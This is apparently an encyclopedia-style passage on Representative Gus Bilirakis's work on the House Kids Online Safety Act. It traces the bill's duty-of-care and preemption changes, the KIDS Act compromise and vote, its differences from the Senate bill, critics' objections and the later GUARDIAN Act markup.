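Most of the argument has been about a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. The Senate's KOSA has a duty of care, so if a video app kept recommending dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder, the FTC could argue that the company should have designed its recommendations differently. The House bill requires only "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of harms, which doesn't include eating disorders.

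### The 2024 bill with Kathy Castor

Bilirakis and Castor introduced the first House version of the Kids Online Safety Act, H.R. 7891, on April 9, 2024. It had 65 sponsors in all, according to Plural Policy's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), and they came from both parties. The bill included a duty of care and let states pass stricter laws, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

That July, the Senate voted 91–3 to pass its own version, combined with a children's privacy bill. The House committee approved H.R. 7891 by voice vote on September 18 (Miller, 2024, *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance*). By then the committee had weakened the duty of care, a change Bilirakis said would help the law survive in court (The Washington Times, 2025). Top Republicans then came out against the bill, and the House never voted on it.

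### The 2025 rewrite

The next version was H.R. 6484, which Bilirakis introduced on December 5, 2025. This time he had no co-sponsors. The duty of care was gone, and platforms would instead need policies on four kinds of harm:

- threats of physical violence
- sexual exploitation
- access to drugs, tobacco, gambling and alcohol
- financial harm from deceptive practices.

Bilirakis said he had made the changes to keep courts from striking the bill down, as they had done with several state laws on children's online safety. Tech Policy Press' *Congress's Bipartisan Child Online Safety Coalition Is Unraveling* quoted him as saying that "a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child". "Don't mistake durability for weakness," he told a hearing on December 2. He also said the bill would hold up in court because it dealt with design features and left protected speech alone.

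He has a point about mental health, because a platform can hardly reduce eating disorders without deciding which posts to show, and courts are wary of laws that push companies to suppress legal speech. But the Senate's duty of care also applies to design features, so covering them does not set his bill apart. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who co-wrote the Senate bill, called it "content neutral" and the First Amendment objection "totally bogus".

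Politics probably mattered too. The Washington Times (2026) reported that House Republicans had rewritten the bill at least three times in two years, partly to make it more acceptable to their own members.

The legal argument also can't explain the other big change, to preemption, because overriding state laws does nothing to protect a federal law from a First Amendment challenge. The new bill stopped states from setting stronger protections than the federal ones, which the 2024 bill had allowed. Castor said the wording in the companion privacy bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. That is much broader than overriding only the state laws that conflict with the federal one, because a company can often obey a state law and a related federal law at the same time.

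In 2024 Florida banned children under 14 from opening accounts on social media with addictive features, and an appeals court had let the state enforce the ban while a lawsuit continued. Soto warned that the federal bills could put the ban at risk. He suggested a compromise in which Congress could reasonably override more state laws if it set a duty of care stricter than most of them, but should leave states free to do more if it set only a bare minimum. The December bill combined a low federal standard with broad preemption, which is inconsistent with his argument.

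### The December markup

Bilirakis's subcommittee took up his bill, KOSA, and 17 others on December 11. He opened by talking about McKenna Brown, a 16-year-old from his area who died after relentless online bullying. The bill would have done less about bullying than her story suggests, because the closest harm it listed was threats of physical violence.

Bilirakis had spent the previous week meeting bereaved parents, and he offered a substitute text that he said reflected only their suggestions. Hendrix (2025) published a transcript of his explanation in *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*. The new text would stop platforms from recommending a minor's profile to adults, restrict the sharing of minors' locations and make more of each platform's safety audit public. It also extended the life of a proposed advisory council from three years to ten, but the bill the House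 later passed does not include the council.

The substitute did not restore the duty of care. Castor said that leaving it out gave large technology companies a pass, and she compared platforms with toy makers, which must sell safe products. She offered the Senate's text as a replacement, then withdrew it after Bilirakis promised to keep working with her. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and paediatrician, called his version "watered down". The subcommittee approved it 13–10 along party lines.

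### From a party-line bill to a compromise

In March 2026 the full committee combined 12 bills into the KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, which Guthrie sponsored. Bilirakis's KOSA became the part on social media. The new text went beyond dropping the duty of care by stating that the section on harms did not impose one, according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*. The committee approved the package on a party-line vote. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called it "a partisan Frankenstein package".

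Guthrie and Pallone announced a deal on June 22. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) described the deal's main parts as privacy protections for minors, a registry of data brokers and a change to preemption.

Companies would need a parent's consent to collect data from children under 14, up from under 13 in current law. Teenagers would get the right to see, correct and delete their data, and companies could no longer show minors targeted advertising.

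Data brokers that trade in minors' data would have to register with the FTC and pay an annual fee. This is much weaker than Pallone's December proposal to ban brokers from selling minors' data. Bilirakis said then that the sheriffs in his district opposed Pallone's bill because police use brokers' data in investigations, and he asked for an exception. Pallone called the registry a first step.

The new text preempts state laws only where they conflict with it, and it lets states give minors greater protection. It does not affect state contract, tort or product liability law, so lawsuits against platforms could continue. Pallone said the wording was meant to let states pass their own duty-of-care laws.

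Democrats got most of what they wanted on preemption, the question of when federal law overrides state law. Bilirakis accepted federal minimum standards for children's safety that states could strengthen, only weeks after arguing for a general privacy law, the SECURE Data Act, that would prevent states from going further.

It is hard to tell how much of the compromise was Bilirakis's doing, because there is no public account of what he asked for or gave up in the talks. Guthrie and Pallone announced it in their own names, but Pallone told the House that he had negotiated it over several months with Guthrie, Bilirakis and Castor. Guthrie called Bilirakis "the author" when introducing him on the floor. Bilirakis clearly wrote the KOSA part and took it through his subcommittee.

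### What the House passed

The KIDS Act would make platforms let minors limit who can contact them, turn off personalised recommendations and restrict features that encourage compulsive use. The most protective setting would be the default. Parents could see their child's settings, limit time and spending, and be notified when someone new tries to message the child. Platforms would need an independent audit every year, and the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law. Other parts cover online games and require age checks on pornography sites.

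The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own KOSA, S. 1748, on August 5. The main differences, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), are these:

| | KOSA section of the KIDS Act (House) | S. 1748 (Senate committee) |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable policies to address listed harms | Reasonable care in designing features, to prevent and reduce listed harms |
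| Harms covered | Severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other restricted products, financial deception | All of those, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and depression and anxiety linked to it |
| Services covered | Mainly social media | Also games, messaging and video streaming |
| When a company "knows" a user is a minor | It knew or should have known | It knew, or the circumstances fairly implied it |

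The House bill is at least as strict as the Senate's on the last point. In December, Pallone and Castor had complained that Bilirakis's version let companies ignore problems.

The KIDS Act also has a section on AI chatbots, which would apply when a company knows or should know that a user is under 17. The chatbot would have to:

- disclose that it is an AI at the start of the first conversation, and again whenever the user asks
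- give details of a crisis hotline if the user brings up suicide
- never falsely claim to be a licensed professional
- suggest a break after three hours of uninterrupted use.

Companies would also need reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs. The National Institutes of Health would run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2026) has no parental controls in its chatbot section, although Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the controls extend to chatbots and Pallone suggested the same on the floor. Under the bill, a parent could limit a child's time on a social network but might not be able to do so on a chatbot. The rule on breaks is also fairly weak, because the bill does not define an interruption and a teenager who stops for dinner might restart the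 clock.

### Bilirakis's speech and the vote

On the House floor on June 29, Bilirakis said KOSA dealt with known dangers to children. He named sexual exploitation and substance abuse, which are on the bill's list of harms, and eating disorders and posts about self-harm, which are not. The bill better supports what he said after the vote, that one troubling post should not lead to a constant stream of posts about depression or suicide. Its limits on recommendations could help with that, although it would not hold a platform responsible for preventing depression itself.

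The House passed the bill that evening by 267 to 117, and Bilirakis voted yes. Republicans backed it by 162 to 32 and Democrats by 104 to 85, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026). Guthrie and Pallone called this an overwhelming bipartisan vote. The House considered the bill under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so it passed with 11 votes to spare.

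### The objections

Supporters of the Senate bill thought the House version was too weak. Blumenthal had already called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, worried that having two bills called KOSA would let Congress pass the weaker one and appear to have acted. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors the Senate bill, also opposed the House version.

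Many of the House bill's supporters agreed that it should go further. Guthrie called it "an important milestone, not a finish line", and Schrier voted for it while asking for a duty of care. Trahan said that she refused to tell families to wait for a perfect bill that might never come, and that its protections would hold up in court.

Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, raised a more specific worry at a briefing held by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. She said the bill would shield companies that argue in court that they have no duty to design safe products. The text addresses this fairly well, since it preserves state tort and product liability law and its statement about the duty of care applies only to the harms it lists. Companies might still cite that statement to persuade a judge that Congress did not want such a duty.

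New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and 44 others had also warned in a May letter that the KIDS Act could stop states from giving children stronger protection. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, said the warning "weighed heavily" on her decision to vote no, according to Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026). The letter came before the June compromise, which addressed much of their complaint.

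Free-speech and privacy groups thought the bill went too far. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the government should go after people who use a service to cause harm, and that the First Amendment does not let the government redesign the service. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the "should have known" standard. He argued that a platform that can be liable for failing to notice a teenager has a strong reason to check everyone's age, probably with identity documents or face scans.

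The bill states that its KOSA section does not require age verification and that officials may not enforce the act based on anyone's viewpoint. This only partly answers Mullin, who accepted that the bill had no explicit age-verification requirement and was writing about what companies would do to avoid being sued. The Congressional Research Service also thought some companies might start verifying ages if either chamber's bill became law. Democrats had asked for a stricter standard so that companies could not ignore the children on their platforms, but that standard also gives companies a reason to collect more data about everyone.

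### The Senate and the Houchin bill

The Senate had not taken up the KIDS Act by September 1. Senate Republicans wanted a children's package that would override some state AI laws, but the House compromise left that out. Both chambers' bills, like the SECURE Data Act, will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends.

On September 1, Bilirakis led a markup that included a bill from Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican. The original bill would have banned children under 16 from having social media accounts. Houchin replaced the ban with a requirement that platforms get a parent's consent before processing the data of anyone under 16, and renamed the bill the GUARDIAN Act. Parents could withdraw consent at any time, which would close the account and delete the data. Houchin said she wanted to "legislate where consensus exists" but did not rule out a ban later, and she pointed out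 that Australia already has one.

There was less consensus than Houchin hoped. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reported that Pallone said he was "dismayed" to see the bill on the agenda and that it contradicted the KIDS Act. The two bills appear to conflict on age, since the KIDS Act requires a parent's consent only for children under 14. They also appear to conflict on private messages. The KIDS Act explicitly does not require anyone to disclose a minor's messages or search history, while Houchin's bill would let parents who close an account download a full record of the child's data. Pallone feared this could expose gay and transgender teenagers who had looked for support online and whose parents were hostile.

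The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote over the Democrats' opposition and sent it to the full committee. A week earlier, state attorneys general had won some of the protections that Congress was still debating. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had agreed in a settlement with them to age verification and time limits for young users.
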